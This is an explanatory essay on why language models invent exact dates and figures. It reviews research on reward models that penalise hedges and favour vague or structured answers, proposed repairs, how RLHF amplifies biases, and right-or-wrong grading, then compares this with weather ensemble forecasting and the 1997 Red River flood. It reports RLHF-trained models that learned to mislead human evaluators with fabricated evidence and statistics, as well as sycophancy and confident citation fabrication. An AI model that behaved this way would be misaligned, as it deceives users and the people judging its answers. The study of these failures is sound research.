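Reward models may penalise doubt, but Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that they tended to favour vague answers over specific ones. Vagueness, which the researchers defined as making many broad claims in place of a few specific ones, was one of five features they studied that can sway a reward model. In their example on the benefits of exercise, the specific answer explained that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague one stated that exercise "helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being".

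The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to build each pair. The model answered a question, rewrote its answer to be broad and general, and then rewrote the broad version to be precise and concrete at roughly the same length. They compared the two rewrites and left out the original answer so that any traces of machine rewriting would appear in both.

They then calculated two figures for each feature. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model gives the higher score to the answer with more of the feature, in this case the vaguer one. What they call miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from that of most human judges. (This is a matter of agreement with people and has nothing to do with whether stated confidence matches the truth.)

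Four reward models scored the vague answer higher in about 61 per cent of pairs on average, and they disagreed with the human majority in more than half. Three commercial models used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also chose vague answers much more often than people did. The reward models also favoured the jargon-heavy answer in 47.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 20.9 per cent for people.

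The samples were small, with only 100 pairs for each feature, so a rate of 61 per cent has a margin of error of nearly ten points either way. Nearly all the vagueness questions were about research on language technology, and three of the researchers judged those pairs themselves because the questions required expert knowledge. The paper does not describe any check on whether the specifics were true. GPT-4o had instructions to make an answer more concrete, and a model may invent details to do that.

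The vague answers also covered more aspects of the topic than the specific ones, and the one printed in full is laid out as a series of points with headings. The same reward models favoured structured answers 89.5 per cent of the time, so part of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for breadth and tidy formatting.

### A penalty for hedges without a reliable reward for detail

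The findings on hedges and vagueness are compatible because the vague answers contained no hedges. "Exercise supports health" is an unqualified assertion that is very hard to get wrong. Reward models seem to favour unqualified assertions, which can be invented dates or safe generalities.

Fein and colleagues' tests on answer length also suggest that extra detail does not always raise an answer's score. They took correct solutions to school maths problems and had a model expand them with more explanation and more thorough steps. The OpenAssistant reward model scored the long correct solutions above wrong ones 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the short correct solutions. The four newer reward models favoured correct solutions over wrong ones more often when the correct solutions were short. One from the Allen Institute for AI went from 81 per cent for short solutions to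 56 per cent for long ones. Developers had trained the newer models on data selected to remove a bias towards length, and apparently overcorrected. A labeller or reward model could easily treat longer explanations and more specific claims alike, though they are different.

The formula predicts invented detail only where g is positive, and g probably depends on the question. If someone asks when a man was born, an answer without the day may look incomplete. But someone who asks how a research field has developed has no particular detail in mind, and a broad survey may look more complete than a close account of one method.

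The checking rate also means something different when a reward model replaces the labeller. An ordinary reward model doesn't look anything up, so it can penalise a wrong date only if it learned something about the right one in training. That is likely for Einstein's birthday and very unlikely for the engraver's. For obscure facts, v is close to zero however carefully the original labellers worked.

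None of these studies compared a precise date with a well-supported decade and checked both against the truth, so the reward for this kind of false precision has not been measured. Their results hint that an unsure assistant might lose less reward by giving a less precise answer without a hedge than by hedging a precise one, because an answer such as "He was born in the 1740s" contains none of the phrases that reward models penalise.

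### Repairing the reward for stated confidence

Leng and colleagues proposed two changes to training, both named after proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO-M changes the reward model. It starts with existing preference data in which one answer is clearly better than the other. The developer adds an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, then makes four versions of each pair: the better answer with high and with low confidence, and the worse answer with high and with low confidence. Further training of the reward model then minimises

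−log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high))

where R is the score and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The first term is small when high confidence raises the score of a better answer, and the second when low confidence raises the score of a worse one.

In one test, a reward model scored the confident copy of a worse answer higher than the less confident copy 94 per cent of the time. After extra training, it did so 38 per cent of the time. For better answers, the rate fell from 97 to 64 per cent, so the model also favoured deserved confidence less often. Its ability to tell better answers from worse ones when neither had a confidence line barely changed.

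PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and corrects its scores during reinforcement learning. The assistant states its confidence in reply to some of the training prompts. The program removes that statement, has the reward model score the bare answer, and compares this score with a running average of recent ones. The final reward is

r + 2 × (r − a) × (s − 0.5)

where r is the score of the bare answer, a the running average and s the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. An answer that scores 2 earns 2.8 with a confidence of 0.9 but only 1.2 with a confidence of 0.1. For an answer that scores 0, high confidence brings the reward down to −0.8, and low confidence raises it to 0.8.

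The table shows calibration errors for Llama 3 8B, a small open model, when it reasoned step by step before answering. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right.

| Test | Ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 25.7 | 19.1 | 15.5 |
| Science exam questions | 8.6 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
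| Common sense | 17.7 | 15.6 | 11.7 |
| Common misconceptions | 47.3 | 42.8 | 32.9 |
| Counting objects | 36.5 | 28.6 | 25.3 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 43.3 | 38.0 |

PPO-M and PPO-C both usually reduced the error, PPO-C by more, but large gaps remained on the harder tests. Accuracy rose on three tests and fell by up to three points on the others. A standard measure of how well the model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones fell on four of the six tests with PPO-M and on three with PPO-C. Some of the reduction in error therefore probably came from the model lowering its confidence in all its answers, right or wrong.

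Both methods also judge answers by the preferences they are meant to correct. If labellers chose an assertive false answer, PPO-M trains the reward model to favour high confidence in it. A further weakness of PPO-C is that its reward changes linearly with s, so the best confidence to state is always 10 or 0, even when an honest answer would be 6. Under a proper scoring rule, stating 6 would then do best.

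### Removing the hedge penalty inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues' repair, mechanistic reward shaping, requires no retraining. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and computes the score from that list in a final step. The repair alters the list just before this step:

1. Collect a few hundred pairs of answers that are identical except for a hedge.
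2. Average the representations of the hedged answers and of the direct ones, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that stands for hedging.
3. For any new answer with representation h, remove the part that lies along this direction: h − (p · h) p.
4. Compute the score from what is left.

After the repair, the average loss of accuracy from hedging the right answer fell from 22.6 points to about zero. Hedging still affected scores, but in a sensible way. In all 20 combinations of reward model and test, the repaired model usually scored the direct answer higher on questions it could answer itself. In 18 of the 20, it usually scored the hedged version higher on questions it got wrong. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the standard test, stayed at 70.1 per cent.

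The effect was modest on more varied requests. Fein and colleagues collected 257 cases from RewardBench 2 in which the repair changed which answer scored higher, and had GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty each answer expressed on a ten-point scale. The answers that scored higher after the repair averaged 3.29, and those that scored higher before it averaged 2.40.

The method needed careful adjustment when applied to labels of low, medium and high confidence. For one reward model, the correlation between the favoured label and whether the model had picked the right answer rose from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the correlation was already 0.35. Removing the whole direction cut it to 0.13, while removing half left it unchanged. The direction evidently carries useful information as well as bias in a model that already links confidence to correctness.

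### Training against vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation, which adds artificial examples to the training data. They took pairs from the reward models' original training data in which neither answer was vague. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer in each pair to make it vague, and the researchers paired this new version, still marked as rejected, with the original chosen answer. Further training included about 1,000 of these new pairs.

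Afterwards, the reward models favoured the vague answer 29.8 percentage points less often, and their disagreement with people fell by 22.7 points. With so few test pairs, the second figure could plausibly be anything from 9 to 36. Scores on RewardBench stayed about the same. The method did not help with structured answers or flattery, where disagreement with people rose by about four or five points, though changes of that size could be chance.

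This repair could make false precision worse. The vague answer loses in every added pair, and the procedure doesn't check whether the specific answer is true. A reward model trained this way may learn to favor specific details whether or not they are true, which would raise g and increase the reward for inventing them. It might also score "the 1740s" lower for being vague. A safer set of examples would include pairs in which a specific answer with an invented detail loses to a less specific answer that the evidence supports.

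### Repairs that create new biases

Fixing one problem with a reward can also create another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a strong reward model and subtracted points for long answers, a common remedy for wordiness. Under the heaviest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who ran only that kind of test would have missed the drop in accuracy. Training without the penalty left both confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged.

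This is probably because hedges make a response longer, so a length penalty discourages them. The reward model adds to this effect because it already scores unhedged text higher.

Lamparth and colleagues also proved that testing a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers can't rule out this kind of failure. Training leads the assistant to produce new answers, which may exploit another bias that barely appeared in the test set. In their proof, the same repaired reward model gets identical test results in four cases that differ only in the assistant at the start of training. The repair succeeds cleanly in one case, succeeds but strengthens another bias in the second, and leaves the assistant worse off in the other two. Even someone who knew the exact quality of every test answer couldn't tell the four cases apart.

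A survey of 30 published repairs for reward model bias found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another. The same researchers also re-tested the length version of mechanistic reward shaping, which several of them had helped to develop, by using repaired reward models to pick the best of many candidate answers. The repair improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models and made them worse for the fifth. Fein and colleagues did not run this kind of test on the version for hedges, and Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only reward models. Leng and colleagues did train assistants with their repairs, but they measured a confidence score attached to the answer, not whether the answer contained unsupported detail.

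Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers try a repair on at least two different starting models and report changes in length, confidence and flattery alongside accuracy. A developer concerned with false precision would also need to count the exact dates and figures the assistant gives and check how many are right.

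## How training and tests turn those scores into invented detail

Users notice the effect of a reward model's scores only once training has changed which answers the assistant gives. This training can turn a slight bias in the scores into a near-constant habit. Pretraining also leaves models prone to inventing dates, and tests that count only right answers give developers little reason to correct this.

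### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a behaviour more common. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Their subject is sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false belief, but the formula holds for any feature that an answer either has or lacks. Suppose a share p of the starting model's answers give an exact date. After ideal training, the share changes by

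p(1 − p) × (D − C) / (pD + (1 − p)C)

Here D is the average of e^(score / β) over answers with an exact date, and C is the same average over answers without one. As before, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Exact dates become more common whenever D is larger than C. The size of the change depends heavily on p(1 − p), which is close to zero if the starting model almost always or almost never gives an exact date.

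The table uses the earlier example, in which 60 per cent of labellers chose the detailed answer and β was 0.1.

| Exact dates before training | Exact dates after training |
|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent | 0.6 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 86 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 98 per cent |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that a highly confident model is largely protected from this effect. For dates, p could also be near 100 per cent. Biographies usually give a full date of birth, so a base model may complete "he was born on" with a full date nearly every time, before any training on labellers' preferences.

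A developer who looks only at average scores can misjudge whether training will favour coarse or detailed answers. Suppose every coarse answer scores 0.5, while one in 20 detailed answers scores 5 and the rest score 0. The coarse answers have the higher average, 0.5 against 0.25. If detailed answers start with a 50 per cent share, that share falls slightly when β is 10, a heavy penalty. It rises to about 84 per cent when β is 1, because stronger optimisation gives more weight to the few very high scores.

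Some developers skip the retraining and have the model write several answers, then show the user the one the reward model scores highest. This has much the same effect as retraining. If one answer in ten contains an exact date, and such answers always outscore the rest, picking the best of 16 produces an exact date 81 per cent of the time.

### More approval for wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on how such training affects human judgment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to write programs and to answer questions about long stories, with an argument for each answer. People then had three minutes to judge whether a story answer was right and ten minutes to judge a program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the models hardly became more accurate. The next table shows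 how often people approved wrong output.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar answers | 41.0 per cent | 65.1 per cent |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 46.7 per cent | 70.2 per cent |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6 per cent | 47.9 per cent |

The models already invented evidence before training, but it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing, and one evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of its made-up statistics. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often.

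A later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the story experiments. The code cut each story from about 5,000 tokens to about 480, which removed the information needed to answer roughly 87 per cent of the questions. The reward model received none of the story. The critics repeated one of the three experiments with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not repeat the human judgments, and accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead.

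The original figures are therefore a poor guide to ordinary training, in which developers try to give both models the relevant text. They may be more relevant to questions like the engraver's birthday, where neither the assistant nor the judge can see the answer and the assistant can earn a reward only by sounding plausible. Even that is uncertain, because when the critics cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose.

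### Calibration before and after post-training

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints two charts of GPT-4's calibration that OpenAI published in 2023. The charts compare the probability the model gave each multiple-choice option with how often that option was right. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made it noticeably less so. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that such training can damage calibration even while accuracy improves. It also reports that models given further training after pretraining are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

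Newer measurements on open models also link preference training to poor calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B, a small model. The base version and the one with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but the version also trained with direct preference optimization was badly calibrated. Reasoning step by step before answering also worsened calibration, even in base models.

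Training may make calibration worse even without the influence of human taste. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained one small model in three ways on identical data. Supervised fine-tuning left it well calibrated, while reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization both made calibration worse. The preference training used no human comparisons. The preferred answer was the correct one, and the rejected answer was a random wrong label or, for trivia and maths, a blank.

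Rewards for correct answers have a similar effect. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracked Llama and Mistral models from the base version through each later training stage. Preference tuning and rewards from automatic checks both increased confident errors, by up to 13.7 times. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), a model trained with rewards for correct decisions still put most of its confidence values near 100 per cent.

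Suppose a model cannot tell the questions in a group apart, and answer X is right for 60 per cent of them and Y for the rest. A calibrated model would give X a probability of 60 per cent. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, X earns 0.6 on average and Y earns 0.4. With β at 0.05, an ideally trained model would answer X almost 99 per cent of the time. X is still right only 60 per cent of the time, so anyone who measures confidence by how often the model repeats an answer will now get a figure that is too high.

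*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can also damage calibration significantly, although *Know When You're Wrong* and *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance* found the opposite. The training examples may explain the disagreement. The two studies with good results mostly fine-tuned on correct answers to the kind of task they tested, whereas the multilingual study used general collections of instructions and replies.

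### Errors that begin in pretraining

Even a well-calibrated base model can invent dates. A model that correctly assigns 14 March a 10 per cent probability will still output a full date, usually a wrong one.

Kalai and colleagues argue that errors of this kind follow from pretraining itself, even if every sentence in the training text is true. They imagine a simpler task, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors, with half the examples of each kind. Any language model can do this sorting if it counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that cannot sort well therefore cannot reliably generate valid statements. Roughly,

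share of generated statements that are wrong ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly

The exact version subtracts two terms, one that is small when possible errors far outnumber valid answers and one that is small when the model is well calibrated.

Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns they can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never read, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the proportion of facts that appear only once in the training text to estimate how many never appeared at all. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. It should get Einstein's right, because that date appears thousands of times, but the engraver's would appear once at most.

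Kalai tried this on his own birthday. In May 2025 he asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it gave 3 July (or 7 March, if that reply put the month first), 15 June and 1 January, but he was born in the autumn.

A finished assistant can still avoid inventing details. A program that answered only from a fixed list and said "I don't know" to everything else would never invent a birthday. Pretraining explains where the guesses come from, but not why developers' later training fails to remove them.

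### Why right-or-wrong grading favours a guess

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests for that. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. The researchers examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained invented facts.

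The same rule discourages less specific answers. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a student who bluffs on a question about a date by writing "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". If a test accepts only the engraver's exact birthday, "14 March 1743" scores 0.10 points on average, while "the 1740s" scores zero even though it is right nine times in ten.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which accompanied the paper, shows how much this kind of grading can hide. The figures below are from its comparison on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* explains that answers are sorted into correct, incorrect and not attempted.

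| Result | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no specific answer | 52 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Right | 22 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Wrong | 26 per cent | 75 per cent |

Ranking the models by accuracy would put the older one, o4-mini, slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. About a quarter of the answers o4-mini gave were right, compared with nearly half for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

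The comparison shows that a developer can remove most wrong answers while losing few right ones. It doesn't show that grading caused o4-mini's guesses, because the two models differ in many other ways. Grading can encourage guessing directly, when a program rewards the model for correct answers during training, or indirectly, when developers choose methods to get a high score on a public test. Nobody has measured how much invented detail comes from each route.

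### What is left for user preference to explain

Some writers blame invented detail almost entirely on human preference. DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that confident fabrication is a structural consequence of training on human feedback, because the people who compare answers reward fluency and penalise doubt. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant with no access to shipping records says that a parcel should arrive within three to five business days.

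Human preferences only partly explain invented detail. Wen and colleagues' models made up evidence before they had any preference training. Automatic correctness checks, which don't involve human taste, also increase confident errors, as does preference training on pairs that no person compared. Preference training also removes some errors. Kalai and colleagues credit it with reducing conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which labellers can often recognise.

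Human preference probably affects how a model presents a guess more than whether it makes one. In the engraver example, pretraining supplies a date, and a reward for correct answers encourages the model to give it. Reward models then discourage the hedge that would have warned the reader, as the previous section described, and may favour an answer with convincing support. This account fits the evidence, but no study has measured how much each factor contributes.

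An experiment that could do so would start with one base model, fine-tune it on one set of examples, and then train four copies that differ only in their reward:

| Copy | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ordinary preference | Labellers compare answers as they normally do |
| Informed preference | The same labellers compare the same answers after seeing the evidence |
| Strict grading | A program gives 1 for the exact answer and 0 for anything else |
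| Graded credit | The program also gives some credit for a true but coarser answer, or for "I don't know" |

The researchers would ask every copy about people whose birth dates range from well known to unrecorded, and count how many exact dates each copy gives and how many are right. Comparing the copies trained on ordinary and informed preferences would show how much invented detail comes from errors that labellers miss. If the informed copy still gave more unsupported dates than the model did before this training, that would suggest labellers want detail even when they can see the evidence is thin. Comparing the copies trained with strict grading and graded credit would show the effect of the test. All four copies would have to end up equally far from the starting model, or differences in the strength of optimisation would confound the results.

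*Know When You're Wrong* comes closest, since it changed the training method while keeping the model and data the same. But it measured confidence rather than detail and used no human preferences.

### Pressure after release

Unlike labellers, users aren't paid or instructed to compare answers, and a developer that trains on their clicks gives weight to whatever pleased them at the time. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's own explanation that it had given too much weight to short-term signals of what users liked. An ICLR Blogposts article also distinguishes feedback from labellers and feedback from users, and attributes the misleading behaviour already seen in commercial systems to the latter.

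The episode concerned flattery, which users notice far more easily than a false birthday, so it is only indirect evidence about dates and figures.

Companies may also fear losing customers, as Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, argues in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. Xing accepts that assistants would invent less if tests penalised wrong answers and models answered only above a set level of confidence. But Xing says users accustomed to confident answers would probably leave if ChatGPT said it did not know in even 30 per cent of cases. Estimating a model's confidence also takes extra computing, so a quick, overconfident answer is cheaper. Xing concludes that business incentives in consumer AI work against reducing invention.

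The cost argument seems sound for services that answer huge numbers of trivial questions. The prediction about users is weaker. OpenAI released a model that declined 52 per cent of SimpleQA's questions, but those are much harder than what people usually ask, so the model may not decline nearly as many everyday questions. Xing's argument is also about an assistant that says it doesn't know, when it can often give a more useful answer, such as "the 1740s". Gaertig and Simmons's participants did not mark advisers down for giving ranges or probabilities. The companies could test whether users would stay with an assistant that answered this way, but none has published such a test.

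Developers' published rules favor caution. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, says that expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, as published in January 2026, asks Claude to acknowledge when it doesn't know something and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Both rules would exclude an unqualified "14 March 1743". How often a model follows them also depends on the rewards and tests described above.

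### How often current models invent details

Results vary widely across recent tests. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked three free models which article of a data-protection law governs a given matter. Half the questions were about the European Union's GDPR, which is widely discussed online, and half were about Saudi Arabia's much less documented equivalent. The instructions let the models say that they were unsure or that no such article existed. Their results on the direct questions were as follows.

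| Model | GDPR, right | Saudi law, right |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 100 per cent | 13 per cent |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94 per cent | 7 per cent |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 per cent | 40 per cent |

The models cited a wrong article in 60 to 77 per cent of their answers to direct questions about Saudi law, compared with at most 6 per cent for the GDPR. Asking in Arabic or English made little difference. The models gave their confidence as 0.8 or higher for 91 per cent of all the invented citations. Usage limits cut the study from 720 planned answers to 372, with only 55 from Gemini, but the gap between the two laws is far too large to be chance.

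When a correct Saudi article existed, 40 per cent of the wrong citations were within three articles of it, and the most common error was to be off by one. The models apparently turned a roughly correct location in the law into an exact article number, much as ChatGPT gave the right year for Mark Bils but made up the day.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini Flash, long texts about a fictional universe and then asked them about facts that the texts never stated. No model made up an answer in 5,760 attempts.

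Part of that perfect score could come from a general tendency to refuse to answer. When Eliav asked the models to confirm a false figure that the text contradicted, they refused more often as the text grew longer. Claude Haiku's refusal rate rose from zero with the shortest text to 90 per cent with the longest it could take. But with the shortest text, no model refused more than 15 per cent of the time, and the models still invented nothing. They can evidently detect when a short text they are given lacks a fact.

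A third test, described in *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (Baxi, 2025), puts more pressure on the model. An interviewer asks about a familiar topic such as natural selection, then for an example, then for a verifiable detail such as a date or name. Next, the interviewer asks the model to assess the views of a made-up expert, such as "Professor Eleanor Vance". Three other models score each reply for accuracy. In 18 per cent of conversations, the reply about the expert scored below 0.5, which roughly means it had more errors than correct statements. Baxi acknowledges that a model may discuss an imaginary professor's thesis out of politeness, so this figure isn't a rate of invention.

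Baxi's overall ranking of nine models is unreliable because its formula divides by a measure of factual accuracy, so a more accurate model can rank lower. Models that gave more accurate replies about the fictional expert did tend to rank lower, with a correlation of −0.82, although Baxi presents this figure as evidence that spotting fabrications makes a model robust.

The results differ mainly because Eliav's models could search a text and find that the answer wasn't there, while Alrajeh's had to rely on memory. A model working from memory has no clear signal that a fact is missing and readily produces something similar. Both studies allowed models to decline, so that option cannot explain the gap. The choice of models might explain some of it, because the studies had no models in common and several of Eliav's were newer.

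How much a model invents also depends on how well the web covers the subject. *PhantomBench* (2026) notes that models invent more about concepts that are rare in their training text, and finds that they treat nonexistent concepts much like rare ones. When questions concerned topics with a broad scientific consensus, only 0.6 per cent of ChatGPT's academic references were invented, according to a study cited in *New sources of inaccuracy*.

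Finally, a question can suggest that an answer exists. Some of Alrajeh's questions asked which article of the Saudi law sets a deadline that appears only in separate regulations. The models named an article in six of nine such cases. Users also suggest that an answer exists when they ask for an exact date that nobody recorded.

Alrajeh's comparison of the two laws also gives evidence about causes, because each model had the same training and instructions in both halves of the test. Any tendency toward specific answers that training had instilled did almost no harm where the model had learned the law.

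## How single weather forecasts misled the people who used them

A computer weather model, like a language model, produces specific details even when nobody could know them. Forecasters have dealt with this for decades while serving a public that often wanted one number. Their mistakes are easier to study than an assistant's because forecasts can be compared with the weather that followed.

### Why a map for day 12 looks as sharp as one for day 2

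A forecast begins with an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere based on observations. The model then uses the equations of physics to move that state forward in short steps. According to *Numerical weather prediction models* from the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, its global model has 2,560 by 1,920 grid points at each of 70 heights, about 344 million in all, and moves forward four minutes at a time for up to six days. One set of starting conditions gives one outcome, which meteorologists call a deterministic forecast, or a single run.

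Observations have gaps and errors, so the analysis is always slightly wrong, and the error grows during the run. Suppose a model starts with a storm 10 km out of place and the error doubles every two days. After t days, the error in kilometres is

10 × 2^(t/2)

which is 20 km at day 2 and 640 km at day 12. (The doubling time is only an illustration. Real errors grow at different rates in different weather, and stop growing once the forecast is no better than a guess based on the season.) On a grid with 9 km squares, the storm is about two squares out at day 2 and about 70 squares out at day 12. The model uses the same grid throughout, so both maps show snow totals for individual towns. Better observations help surprisingly little: with this doubling time, halving the starting error gains only two more days of equally good forecasts.

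In WDEF's *Extreme social media forecasts cause concern for emergency managers, meteorologists* (2025), Austen Onek, chief meteorologist at a Tennessee television station, compares forecasting to looking down a road. From far away, an observer can tell a truck from a small car but can't read its licence plate. Onek considers forecasts beyond 72 hours useful for trends, not for specific storms. Yet a single run of a weather model shows specific storms however far ahead the forecast goes. Because the model follows real physics, these details always look plausible, and the map doesn't show when they stop being reliable.

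### How many runs become a probability

An ensemble is a set of runs from slightly different starting conditions. The Met Office builds its global ensemble as follows:

1. Forecasters' computers produce the analysis, the best estimate of the atmosphere now.
2. They make 17 altered copies of it, with changes small enough to be consistent with the uncertainty in the observations. Together with the original, this gives 18 starting points.
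3. They run the model from each one, with small random variations in the model itself, since its equations are approximations.
4. They add the 18 runs from the previous cycle, which makes 36.
5. For any event, such as more than four inches of snow in a town, they count the runs in which it happens.

Robbins (2021) explains in *Use of ensemble forecast products at the Met Office* that if an event happens in 9 of 36 runs, its estimated chance is 25 per cent. Runs that stay close together indicate a predictable situation, and runs that spread out indicate an unpredictable one. The three birthdays that ChatGPT gave for Mark Bils can be read in much the same way, since they agreed on the year but gave different dates. But the Met Office bases the size of the changes it makes between runs on known errors in observations, and the randomness in a language model's answers has no such basis.

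The share of runs that predict an event is only an estimate of its probability. If heavy snow has a 5 per cent chance, there is about a 16 per cent chance that none of 36 independent runs will show it, so "0 of 36" does not mean snow is impossible. The runs in an ensemble can also differ too little from one another, which makes the forecast overconfident, much like a language model that gives too narrow a range. In *30 years Exploiting Ensemble Weather Forecasts at the Met Office*, Mylne describes this as a continuing problem for ensembles detailed enough to simulate individual storms, and suggests combining ensembles from several models.

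Forecasters can also average the model runs. The runs differ more about where snow will fall in forecasts for later days, so the averaged map shows less local detail. But an average can also give false precision. If half the runs predict 16 inches of snow for a town and half predict none, the average is 8 inches, which no run predicted.

The Met Office used the spread of its ensemble forecasts to set warnings for the "Beast from the East", a storm that hit Britain on 1 March 2018. Three days ahead, forecasters could be highly confident of heavy snow showers near the north-east coast, but heavy snow in south-west England was very uncertain. The Met Office issued a yellow warning for the south-west, meaning a low likelihood of severe effects, and raised it to red as the uncertainty fell. A single run would have shown either heavy snow in the south-west or none.

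### The Red River flood of 1997

In April 1997 the Red River of the North flooded the neighbouring cities of Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota. The National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003) puts the losses at $3.6 billion. Nearly 90 per cent of the area flooded, though nobody there died. The National Weather Service, the US government's forecaster, had expected a record flood since February. Its figures for the river's crest, or highest level, changed as follows.

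| Date in 1997 | Crest at East Grand Forks |
|---|---|
| 28 February | 47.5 feet with no more rain or snow, 49 feet with a normal amount |
| March | 49 feet again |
| 14 April | 50 feet |
| 17 April | 52 feet |
| 18 April | 54 feet |
| 22 April | 54.4 feet (the actual crest) |

The cities raised their dikes to withstand 52 feet, the 49-foot figure plus a 3-foot margin. The dikes gave way on 18 April.

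The 49-foot figure came from an outlook, an early estimate issued before the regular forecasts. The river had about an even chance of rising higher. *Service Delivery*, part of the National Weather Service's assessment of the flood, reports that the river had reached or passed the higher outlook figure in 6 of 12 outlooks between 1980 and 1997. But many people took the outlook's two figures, 47.5 and 49 feet, as the minimum and maximum. Others took the later crest forecasts as certain, or as levels the river would not exceed.

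Staff had generally qualified their forecasts and discussions in words, but none of the forecasts gave a numerical measure of uncertainty. The assessment still found that "many users developed a false sense of precision". The National Research Council notes that earlier forecasts for East Grand Forks had been off by about 10 per cent, or 5 feet in a flood of this size, so a 3-foot margin was smaller than an ordinary error.

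The assessment attributes much of the misplaced certainty to repetition. The agency issued the 49-foot figure in February and again in March, and kept citing it after a blizzard on 5 and 6 April. Forecasters needed until 14 April to work out the blizzard's effect on the river. Residents had expected any increase in the figure to come at once, so the unchanged number could easily suggest that the extra snow made no difference.

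The 1979 flood made the 49-foot forecast even more reassuring. The river had reached 48.8 feet that year and the city had survived, so a crest only 0.2 feet higher sounded like a flood that residents already knew how to handle. The agency had also forecast 49 feet in 1979 and been almost exactly right, which gave people a good reason to trust the same number in 1997. Sah and colleagues' participants likewise trusted confident advisers who had been right before.

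From 14 April the forecasts rose in steps of half a foot to a foot. Each rise led the people building emergency levees to add "just one more foot", until it was too late to move resources to critical buildings or neighbourhoods on higher ground. A forecast range of 49 to 55 feet on 14 April might have led them to consider moving resources earlier. Fargo, upstream, sacrificed some streets to protect the rest of the city, whereas Grand Forks and East Grand Forks tried to save everything.

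### An error that more runs would have missed

The forecasts rose because forecasters gradually realised that their rating curve was wrong, not because the weather changed or because they expected much more water. They had estimated how much water would flow past the city, then used the curve, a graph based on past measurements, to convert that flow into a height. Those measurements went no higher than 48.8 feet, so the forecasters had to guess how the curve continued. The US Army Corps of Engineers had been using a different curve, which turned out to be more accurate.

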